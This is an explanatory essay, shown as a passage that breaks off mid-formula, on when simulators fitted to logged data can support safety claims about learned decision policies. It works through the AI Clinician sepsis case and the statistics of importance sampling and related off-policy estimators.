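# When can simulators built from logged data support safety claims about learned policies?

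## What is a simulator built from logs, and what counts as a safety claim?

A simulator built from logs is a computer program that imitates some part of the world, such as a patient, a robot's workbench or the users of a chatbot, and bases its responses at least partly on records of what happened there. Researchers use such simulators to test decision rules that a machine has learned, usually because testing them in the real world would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, is the source of most of the reasons for caution.

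### The setting

*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) is about tutoring software that picks a pupil's next exercise. The observation is what the software knows about the pupil before each exercise, such as recent answers, time taken and topics covered. The state is the pupil's full condition, including tiredness and anything else the software cannot observe. The action is the choice of difficulty, and the outcome is the pupil's answer. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, and a policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the observations so far.

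Suppose a school has run the software for three years and kept all the records. Those records are the log, and the rule the software used to pick exercises is the behaviour policy. Anyone can inspect that rule because it is software, but in a hospital the behaviour policy is the habits of a few hundred doctors, which nobody can write down. When the vendor proposes a new rule for picking exercises, that rule is the target policy, the one whose value or safety somebody wants to judge. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how the target policy would perform from a log that a different policy produced.

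Here, a safety claim is a statement about harm under a policy in real use. A high average reward may or may not support such a claim. In the tutoring study, the reward stands in for a good balance between challenge and attainability, and the study makes clear that it does not directly measure what pupils learn in the long run. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a policy rewarded only for hitting blood pressure targets, which may overdose patients on vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, and harm them later.

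A little notation makes it clearer what a simulator has to supply. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed logs, write the probability of a whole course of events τ, from the first state to the last, as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ gives the chance that a case starts in state $s_0$, $\pi$ gives the chance that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $T$ gives the chance that state $s_{t+1}$ comes next. Changing the policy changes only $\pi$, since $d_0$ and $T$ are properties of the world. Anyone who knew $d_0$ and $T$ could judge any policy without deploying it. They would draw a starting state, alternate between drawing an action from the policy and drawing the next state until the case ended, and count the harms over many such runs. A fitted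 simulator is an attempt to do this with a $T$ estimated from a log, and most of its potential problems come from errors in that estimate.

### Why people turn to logs

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error in the environment itself. In medicine, this is unacceptable. Levine and colleagues consider even a fully trained policy a difficult prospect for clinicians, and they rule out treating patients with a partly trained one. Testing robots raises a similar problem. Someone has to set out a real stove and real broken glass to find out whether a household robot will put plastic on the stove or leave the glass on the floor. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, points out that such trials can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. For AI agents that act on computers, the concern is live systems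 and private data. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) list cost, safety risks and privacy as the usual reasons for keeping agents in an artificial environment.

Reusing an existing log, by contrast, exposes no new patient or pedestrian to the policy. The log also contains real cases in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. That matters because invented test cases tend to reflect what their inventor already had in mind.

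### Five kinds of environment

Very different programs are called simulators. The useful way to sort them is by how much of each comes from data.

The simplest simulator built from logs is a table of transition counts. The analyst sorts situations into a finite number of states and counts how often each next state followed each combination of state and action. If the log holds 200 cases of a high dose in state 12, and 30 of them moved to state 40, the simulator makes that move with probability 0.15. Every probability comes from the log, so a combination of state and action that the log lacks has no probability unless the analyst makes one up. The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, was learned from a table like this, built from intensive-care records.

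A neural network that predicts the next observation can return a prediction for any action, recorded or not, by generalising from its training data, which makes it useful but risky. Google DeepMind, for example, built a robot simulator by further training Veo, a video-generation model, on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, the model generates the next images for four cameras. The policy receives those images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Much of what this simulator encodes about objects comes from Veo's general training on video, and only part comes from the robot recordings.

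In a mechanistic model, people write the equations and use data only to set the constants. The Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body, is broadly a model of this kind. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pulse's earlier assessment consisted of comparing its outputs with values from the medical literature and from experts. A mechanistic model can reasonably predict the effect of a dose that no doctor in the log ever gave, but only if its equations hold at that dose, because fitting the constants better can't correct equations that are wrong there.

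In the newest kind of simulator, a language model plays the environment. The policy under test is usually an AI agent, and a second model writes the web page, the tool's reply or the customer's next message. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a text world model: it takes a state and an action and returns a text describing what comes next. These simulators vary widely in how much they rely on logged data. Some developers train the model on recorded transitions, in one case on 1.06 million real web sessions. Others instruct a general-purpose model to behave like a customer, without using any logs of the customers in question. Still others have a language model write ordinary code, which serves as the environment and behaves the same way each time. The prompted version hardly counts as "built from logs", but people use it for the same purpose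 and draw the same sorts of conclusions from it.

Plain replay does not estimate how the environment would respond to a policy. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write one in its place. The context is real, but the test ends with the new reply, because the user's next message, if the record has one, answered the old reply. Replay is therefore an open-loop test, meaning that the environment does not respond to what the policy does. The other four arrangements can run in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the policy meets next. This difference matters a good deal because much real harm builds up over several steps, but closed-loop results are only as reliable as the responses they depend on.

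### Four claims of rising strength

"The policy did well in simulation" can support a modest statement or a very bold one. It helps to separate four.

1. A ranking claim: policy A is better than policy B.
2. An average claim: the new policy is on average no worse than present practice.
3. A rate claim: harm occurs less often than a stated rate.
4. A range claim: no severe harm occurs anywhere in a stated range of conditions.

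A ranking claim requires the least accuracy from a simulator, because errors that affect both policies equally don't change their order. Google DeepMind's video model correctly ranked eight versions of a robot policy by success rate, even though its predicted rates were all too low. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of learned environments for testing robots, uses the correlation between simulated and real success rates as a key measure of quality. This measure suits ranking claims but not stronger ones, because a simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1. In principle, a ranking claim needs evidence that the simulator's errors affect both policies about equally, but this condition can fail. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy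 that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

An average claim compares an estimate for the new policy with the logged result of present practice, so the simulator's errors no longer cancel. Simulating present practice as well gives limited help, because the simulator was fitted to that practice and is probably most accurate there. Supporting the claim requires an estimate of the new policy's real average outcome, with a margin of error whose pessimistic end is no worse than today's result. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a standard of this type for driverless vehicles, defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A treatment policy that helps most patients slightly but kills a few could meet such a standard, because the benefits to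 the majority can outweigh the deaths in the average.

A rate claim puts a number on how often a particular kind of harm occurs. The same regulation gives manufacturers an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation ($10^{-7}$ per hour). To support such a claim, the evidence must put an upper limit on the harm's frequency, and the test cases must occur in the same proportions as in real use, or the analyst must correct for the difference. The simulator must also be accurate for the unusual sequences of events that end in a death, and accuracy during ordinary hours is only weak evidence of that. Rare events are also hard to measure with replay. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

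A range claim covers every condition in a stated range, however rare, so a single counterexample refutes it. Under the 2022 regulation, a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is stricter about cars that park themselves, which must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. Test runs alone can't establish a range claim, because even a thousand without a failure leave gaps between the conditions tested. In principle, one needs either a mathematical argument that covers the whole range or a search for the worst case, together with some reason to think that nothing worse lies between the points searched. The simulator must be accurate at each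 of those points, including ones that hardly ever occur in the log. Refuting a range claim is far easier, because the simulator only has to be right about the failures found in it. Google DeepMind's team, for example, searched its simulator for unsafe robot behaviour and then reproduced examples on real hardware.

The claims are ordered by how much a simulator has to get right, but a claim does not necessarily imply the one before it. A car might never hit a pedestrian inside the stated range but hit them regularly outside it, and a policy can stay below a generous harm rate while doing worse than the people it replaces.

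### The gap between the log and the claim

All four claims concern what would happen if the target policy acted, but the log shows what happened when the behaviour policy acted. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this difference using two probabilities. A log provides $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of next state $s'$ among recorded cases in which somebody chose action $a$ in state $s$. Judging a policy requires $P_a(s' \mid s)$, the chance of $s'$ if the action is imposed, regardless of what anyone would have chosen.

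The two can differ because people choose actions for reasons. Gottesman and colleagues describe severely ill sepsis patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients but still fare worse because they were sicker. If the log doesn't record how sick they were, a simulator fitted faithfully to it will reproduce the association between early fluids and bad outcomes, making early fluids look harmful. The simulator may still predict further records from the same hospital very well, since the same doctors are choosing treatments for the same reasons. Cornish and colleagues therefore judge a simulator by how well it captures responses to interventions, rather than how well it imitates the process without intervention. They call a simulator that meets this standard "interventionally correct".

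Logs also omit many possible courses of action. Three yes-or-no decisions, say on ventilation, sedation and vasopressors, allow eight courses of treatment, and each patient's record contains only one. Levine and colleagues describe learning from a log as answering "what if" questions, and they note that the point of a learned policy is to act differently from the log, presumably better. The more the policy differs from the logged decisions, the fewer recorded cases are relevant to evaluating it.

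Three conditions, taken together, would let an analyst cross from the log to the claim, given enough data.

- No hidden confounder: the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, which in a hospital means, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) spells out, all the information that clinicians used in deciding on treatment.
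- Overlap: in situations like those the target policy will meet, the behaviour policy sometimes took each action that the target policy would take, a condition that *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) warns can fail when the logged decisions came from a rule that always or nearly always picks the same action.
- A stable and accurately recorded process: the world responds to actions in the same way during real use as it did while the log was filling up, and the entries correctly state what was done, when, and what followed.

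An analyst can roughly check overlap by counting cases, but counting does not reveal a cause that nobody recorded or an incorrect entry that looks correct.

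## What happened when sepsis treatment policies were judged on hospital records?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, its most severe stage, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality at that stage at over 40%. Doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They give intravenous fluids until the patient stops improving, then add vasopressors if the shock persists.

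Excess fluid builds up in the body and can damage organs, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to risk bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about the right balance, so similar patients receive quite different doses. Hospital records therefore cover many doses, and machine learning might be able to use them to find which ones worked best.

### How the developers built the AI Clinician

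*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used records of 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The data for each admission consisted of 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

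A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour snapshots from 80% of the admissions into 750 groups with similar readings. These groups became the states, along with two end states for death and discharge. To define the actions, the developers divided the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step into five levels, one for no dose and four that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining the levels gave 25 possible treatments. The developers built their table of transition counts from these states and treatments, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often.

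The developers set the reward at +100 if a patient lived and −100 if the patient died. They then used policy iteration to find a treatment policy. The computer starts with an arbitrary policy and uses the table to calculate the expected reward from every state under that policy. It then switches each state to the treatment with the highest expected reward, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy is the best possible one for the table, but it is the best for patients only if the table is right about what the treatments do.

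Clustering can produce different groups on each run, so the developers repeated the procedure 500 times and obtained 500 candidate policies. The choice of groups can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned policies from a similar set of MIMIC-III patients using 100 groups. When they reran the clustering from different random starts, the new policies agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

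The developers chose among the 500 policies using a form of importance sampling, which estimates a policy's score by reweighting recorded patients. A patient counts for more if the policy was likely to give the doses that the patient received. The developers scored the policies on the 20% of admissions they had set aside and kept the one whose score had the highest lower bound. The top score among so many candidates is usually due partly to luck, so the chosen policy needed a second test on new data. The developers tested it on 79,073 admissions from another database, covering 128 intensive-care units across the United States. The median estimated score there was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, which on average recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

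If we ignore a small discount on later rewards, a score of $v$ corresponds to a death rate of $(100 - v)/200$, so those two scores imply death rates of about 22% and 8%. That would cut deaths by nearly two thirds, and accounting for the discount makes the implied cut larger. In the registration of a later study, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the team itself estimated a relative reduction of 10%.

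### The policy of giving nothing

The developers had also scored two policies that nobody would use. One picks treatments at random, and the other gives no patient fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the no-treatment policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 runs. It is hard to believe that intensive-care patients with sepsis would do better if doctors withheld both treatments from all of them, so the score must depend on something besides how good the treatment is.

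The explanation is that reweighting judges the no-treatment policy almost entirely on patients who received no treatment, and most of those patients didn't need any. In principle the weights correct for this, because very sick patients who went untreated are rare and so count heavily. But the correction works only if the log contains enough such patients and records how sick they were. Gottesman and colleagues, a group that includes three of the AI Clinician's developers, met the same problem. One of their estimators ranked the no-treatment policy above every other policy they tried, and their learned policy's score was based on an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients.

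Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that this explained the no-treatment policy but said it did not apply to their own policy, the AI Clinician. They argued that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

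This defence is weak, because the policy's recommendations came from the transition table. The reweighting came afterwards, to select and score finished policies, so a bias in the score need not show up in the doses. The score would be biased if the patients who happened to receive the AI Clinician's doses were healthier than others in the same state, and that can happen even when the policy recommends plenty of vasopressor.

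A patient's weight does not depend on the outcome, so Jeter and colleagues were imprecise when they wrote that the highest weights went to actions that matched the doctors' and led to good outcomes. For each decision, the analyst divides the probability that the target policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would, then multiplies these ratios over the patient's stay. Two patients who pass through the same states and receive the same doses get the same weight even if one dies, although the death does lower the policy's score.

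Their objection does hold when the AI Clinician and the doctors disagree. Suppose a patient dies after a treatment that the AI Clinician would not have given. The death counts fully against the doctors but almost disappears from the AI Clinician's score, whether or not its own choice would have saved the patient. The developers replied that little can be inferred when the two policies differ, whichever of them was right. That is true, but it is also a reason to distrust a confident score for a policy that often differs from the doctors'.

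The developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the policy's recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommendation.

### A simulator that matched the death rate

Jeter and colleagues also complained that nobody had shown how well the transition table fitted the patients. The developers responded by using the table to simulate 2.5 million patients, treating them as the doctors would have. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average course lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

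A simulator built from a table of counts matches the log's death rate and average course length almost automatically. Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients and 14,420 steps, with 225 deaths and 775 discharges. A simulator that puts all living patients into a single state would give every step a 225 in 14,420 chance of death and a 775 in 14,420 chance of discharge. It would reproduce the death rate of 22.5% and the average course of 14.42 steps, even though it doesn't distinguish dying patients from recovering ones. A real table with 750 states also reproduces the log's figures, because the flows into and out of each state add up to the log's totals. Comparing these figures can catch a programming mistake, but it reveals almost nothing about how patients would fare on other doses.

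### Hours of low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of such a policy to examine what it would do to individual patients. They used data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, about 40% of whom died. They shortened the time steps from four hours to one because vasopressors act almost at once, and a longer step can hide both a sudden fall in blood pressure and the response to it. Their best policy scored about 40, which they equated with a death rate of roughly 30%. Yet for one patient whose course they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment between about hours 20 and 35, although blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of that time.

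The developers objected that this was a single patient and a different model. They also pointed out that a log of patients who all received both drugs leaves out many of the hardest decisions, those about whether to start a drug at all. They found the patient odd because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests that the doctors had a reason the record doesn't show.

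These are fair objections to judging the AI Clinician by this example. But one case is enough to show that a policy built in this general way can appear to neglect a patient for hours despite a high score, and that the average score alone would not reveal it.

The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the policy for restoring blood pressure, since that is what both drugs do in the short term. The developers answered that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term readings sometimes worsen survival. That is a reasonable argument for making survival the goal, but a reward that arrives only at the end of a stay gives an analyst very little information for judging any single dose. Gottesman and colleagues give this as one reason sepsis policies are hard to evaluate.

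### The U-curve

The developers also made an argument that did not depend on reweighting. For each patient in the national database, they compared the doses given with the doses that the AI Clinician recommended, then plotted the death rate against the difference. The death rate was lowest where the difference was close to zero and rose as doctors gave more or less than the recommendation. This U-shaped pattern does not by itself prove that departing from the AI Clinician's advice causes more deaths.

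Gottesman and colleagues tested that reading by drawing the same graph for a policy learned from MIMIC-III and for two obviously bad policies, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. All three produced a U-curve, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy is the simplest example of how this happens. It always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference is just the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so deaths rise with the difference even if the drug helps every one of them. The other two policies show the same pattern because of how analysts group doses into bands. Most doses are small and a few are enormous, so the typical dose in every band except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the graph. When a policy recommends any band below the top one, the difference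 is therefore again roughly the dose received.

The AI Clinician's own figures suggest that much of its agreement with doctors was of this uninformative kind. Its vasopressor dose was very close to the doctors' 58% of the time. But patients in that database were on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from steps when patients received none. Patients who need no vasopressor usually have better prospects to begin with.

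The curve had other problems. The developers had averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so, as they acknowledged, a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match. Jeter and colleagues found that the fluid curves disagreed between databases. In MIMIC-III, deaths nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than recommended, while in the national database a shortfall of as much as 1.2 litres made no visible difference to mortality. The developers attributed this partly to the smaller MIMIC-III sample and partly to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluids is harmful.

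The U-curve is therefore very poor evidence that a policy is good, let alone safe. Yet it appears again in the registration of the AI Clinician's first hospital study, as part of the case for clinical testing. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) also made a strong claim from another retrospective analysis of the same records. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, they claimed treatment decisions better than any human's.

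### Counting hazardous recommendations

The developers had always presented the 2018 system, the AI Clinician, as a proof of concept, and in their reply to Jeter and colleagues they called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They then looked for particular dangers. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked expert clinicians to help define four decisions that would be hazardous for most patients, and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose them across 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. One definition uses central venous pressure, a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

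| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and much fluid already retained: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

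Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards, but on the other, third in the table, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

On these records, the AI Clinician left very low blood pressure untreated less often than doctors did, which partly addresses the concern about the patient Jeter and colleagues described. Counting specific hazards also bears more directly on safety than an average score does.

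The comparison with doctors is less reliable than it looks. Festor and colleagues concede that some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate. The records may include dying patients whose doctors had stopped trying to raise their blood pressure, and patients with a brain haemorrhage may need a pressure that would be dangerous for others. Counting such decisions as mistakes makes the AI Clinician look safer by comparison. The retrained policy's test was also easy, because the policy had been penalised for the same four hazards that the researchers then counted, and they counted them in the training data.

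A hazardous recommendation is also not the same as harm to a patient. Festor and colleagues checked what the policy would recommend in situations produced by the doctors' treatment, then moved on to the next recorded moment. If the AI Clinician had been choosing the doses, its earlier choices would have led patients into different situations, which may or may not have been safer. The researchers did not estimate what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, citing the difficulty of off-policy evaluation.

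They did, however, publish new overall scores, which should worry anyone who relies on the method. The doctors scored 0, the original AI Clinician 99.5 and the retrained version 90. If the scale is the same as in 2018, a score of 99.5 means that virtually every patient survives, and a score of 0 means that half of the doctors' patients die. In reality, about 19% of the MIMIC-III patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days.

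### Doctors as a safeguard

A hospital would probably use the AI Clinician to advise doctors, who could reject a bad dose. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) tested that safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite, a mock hospital room with a mannequin and working monitors. Each doctor was given six cases, two of which came with unsafe advice. The doctors prescribed doses, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided whether to stop it.

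The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. In one unsafe case per doctor, an experimenter playing the bedside nurse tried to change the doctor's mind. Nearly all held firm, but two junior doctors accepted the unsafe advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe. They did not look longer at its explanations, or significantly longer at the patient's other data.

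A safeguard that stops most obvious errors is worth having, and the experiment measured it in a closed loop with real doctors, which could not have been done with hospital logs. But the researchers designed the unsafe advice as sudden underdosing or overdosing that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, so the 83% success rate is weak evidence about subtler errors. The case for the AI Clinician has always been that doctors do not know the best dose. Where that is true, they cannot reliably tell whether an unfamiliar recommendation is an improvement or a mistake.

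### Testing in real hospitals

Two registered studies were meant to bring the AI Clinician into British intensive-care units. In the first, XP1, researchers planned to run it in "shadow mode" on about 15 patients. The doctors on duty would not see its advice, so it could not influence treatment, and researchers could compare its recommendations with what the doctors did. Shadow mode tests whether the software works on live records and on patients unlike those in Boston a decade or two earlier, but it cannot show what the recommended doses would have done, because nobody gives them.

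The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with 64 doctors and patients taking part in total. Its stated aim was to test whether real-time use is feasible before a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. XP2's registry entry describes XP1 as already carried out, although XP1's entry still lists it as enrolling. Imperial planned to run XP2 between February and June 2023 and last updated its entry in February 2023. A 2026 copy of the registry still lists XP2 as not yet enrolling, and neither study's entry reports any results.

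## Why does reweighting recorded cases break down?

The AI Clinician's developers used importance sampling to choose and score their policy, and a version of the same method ranked a "give nothing" policy above the doctors' own. The arithmetic is simple and is correct when its conditions hold, but the number of patients it needs rises very steeply with the number of decisions in each stay.

### One decision, then thirteen

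Suppose 100 patients look alike in their records. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose and 80 a low dose, and 4 of the 20 died. A new policy would give all 100 the high dose. The probability of a high dose was 0.2 under the doctors and is 1 under the new policy, so each high-dose patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each low-dose patient gets a weight of zero. The 20 high-dose patients then count as 100 and their 4 deaths count as 20, so the estimated death rate is 20%.

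With several decisions, the analyst multiplies the ratios together. If $\pi_e$ is the target policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, a patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The probability of a patient's whole course also depends on the starting state and on how the body responds to each dose. These factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the analyst divides one probability by the other. This makes the method very attractive, because the analyst doesn't have to model how patients respond to treatment.

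It also explains why the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repeated logs. Write $p_b(\tau)$ and $p_e(\tau)$ for the probability of a course of events $\tau$ under each policy, and $R(\tau)$ for its outcome. The expected value of the weighted outcome is

$$\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_e(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is the target policy's true average. Reweighting works only if the log has overlap and no hidden confounder, and the analyst knows the doctors' probabilities. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the policy must also not depend on the cases used to score it.

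An unbiased estimate from a single log can still be far from the true value. Suppose a policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state, and doctors match it with probability 0.7 at each of 13 steps. The chance that they match at all 13 steps is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%. Out of 3,855 patients, about 37 would match, each with a weight of about 103, and the rest would have a weight of zero. If doctors matched with probability 0.9, about a quarter of the patients would remain, each with a weight of about 4.

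In this example the variance of the weight over $H$ steps is $0.7^{-H} - 1$, so each extra decision multiplies it by roughly 1.4. Jiang and Li describe the same exponential growth as typical of importance sampling. They also show how to get a guaranteed margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages:

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $b$ is the range of values that one case can contribute, $n$ is the number of cases, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, the margin on a death rate estimated from the 3,855 patients is about 9 percentage points if doctors match the policy with probability 0.9. At 0.7 it is about 226 points, which is useless because a death rate can only range from 0 to 100%.

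Jiang and Li note that strict intervals like these are usually too pessimistic and that analysts tend to use a normal approximation instead. At 0.7, with a true death rate of 20%, the approximation gives a margin of about 14 points. A range of 6% to 34% is too wide to support an average claim that compares a policy with doctors who lose 20% of their patients. Rate claims about rarer harms are even harder to support, since a harm that affects one patient in a hundred would probably not appear among 37 patients.

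Real data can be worse than the example. Gottesman and colleagues found 25 test patients whose recorded treatment matched their learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because longer stays give the policy and the doctors more chances to disagree. They also tested the deterministic policy closest to practice, which always takes the doctors' most common action in each state. It matched only 167 of the 3,855 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps. Analysts who use this method to score a policy for managing days of sepsis are mostly looking at patients with about a day or less of recorded treatment.

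### Overlap over a whole stay

Formally, overlap requires $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ to be above zero wherever $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ is. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that when this condition fails, ordinary importance sampling is biased because it omits whatever the missing actions would have contributed. The direction of the error therefore depends on the scoring. The estimate in effect counts every unsupported case as a death if survival scores 1 and death 0, but as a survivor if survival scores 0 and death −1.

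A log can meet the overlap condition and still be of little use. An action that doctors take once in a thousand similar cases gets a weight of 1,000, so the analyst needs many thousands of cases before the estimate is stable. Overlap at each step also does not guarantee overlap across a whole hospital stay. The AI Clinician study left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which is a sensible check on single steps, but a sequence of 13 individually uncommon doses may never have been given to any patient.

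Learning tends to make this worse, because an algorithm that searches for the highest value tends to choose treatments with little evidence against them. Gottesman and colleagues saw their learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of those patients aggressively and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a bad record and minimal treatment had hardly any record. The policies' recommendations were therefore concentrated where the log contained the least evidence about them. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, also find that a large gap between a learned policy and clinical practice limits how reliable importance sampling can be.

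### Estimators that give something up

Statisticians have known about the variance problem for decades and have several ways to reduce it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes that occurred. This is a real improvement, because Gottesman and colleagues' unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. The method adds some bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

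A weighted estimate can look plausible and still be unreliable. If one patient has almost all the weight, the estimate is roughly that patient's outcome. Gottesman and colleagues treat wild unweighted estimates as a reason to doubt the weighted ones too, and I think they are right.

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, because later doses cannot change earlier rewards. This helps when rewards are frequent, as with blood sugar readings in diabetes. It doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, because that reward is still weighted by the product of all the ratios. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, a weighted, per-decision estimator ranked the no-treatment policy first, so neither refinement removed the advantage a policy gets from being scored on healthier patients.

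Marginalised importance sampling replaces the long product with a single ratio, which is how often the target policy would reach a given state and take a given action, divided by how often the behaviour policy did. This avoids the exponential growth, but the analyst has to estimate how often the target policy would reach each state, which the log does not directly show.

Fitted Q evaluation does without weights altogether. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ and the target policy makes every later decision. It should satisfy

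$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. The analyst starts with a rough guess at $Q$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded step, fits a regression to the results, and repeats until the numbers settle. Averaging over patients' starting states then gives the policy's value. Every recorded step contributes, even from patients whose doctors soon departed from the policy, so the variance is much lower.

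Fitted Q evaluation loses the guarantee against bias. For a treatment that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, the regression extrapolates from other patients, and Jiang and Li warn that the resulting error is generally hard to measure from the data. The method does seem good at ranking policies. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared four kinds of estimator on a simulated sepsis task and found that fitted Q evaluation consistently ranked candidate policies best, though it required a lot of computation. This result is useful evidence for claims about ranking, but not for the stronger kinds of claim.

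The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from a fitted prediction and uses the weights to correct the prediction's errors. For a single decision with ratio $\rho$, the estimate from one case is

$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\bigl(r - \hat R(s,a)\bigr)$$

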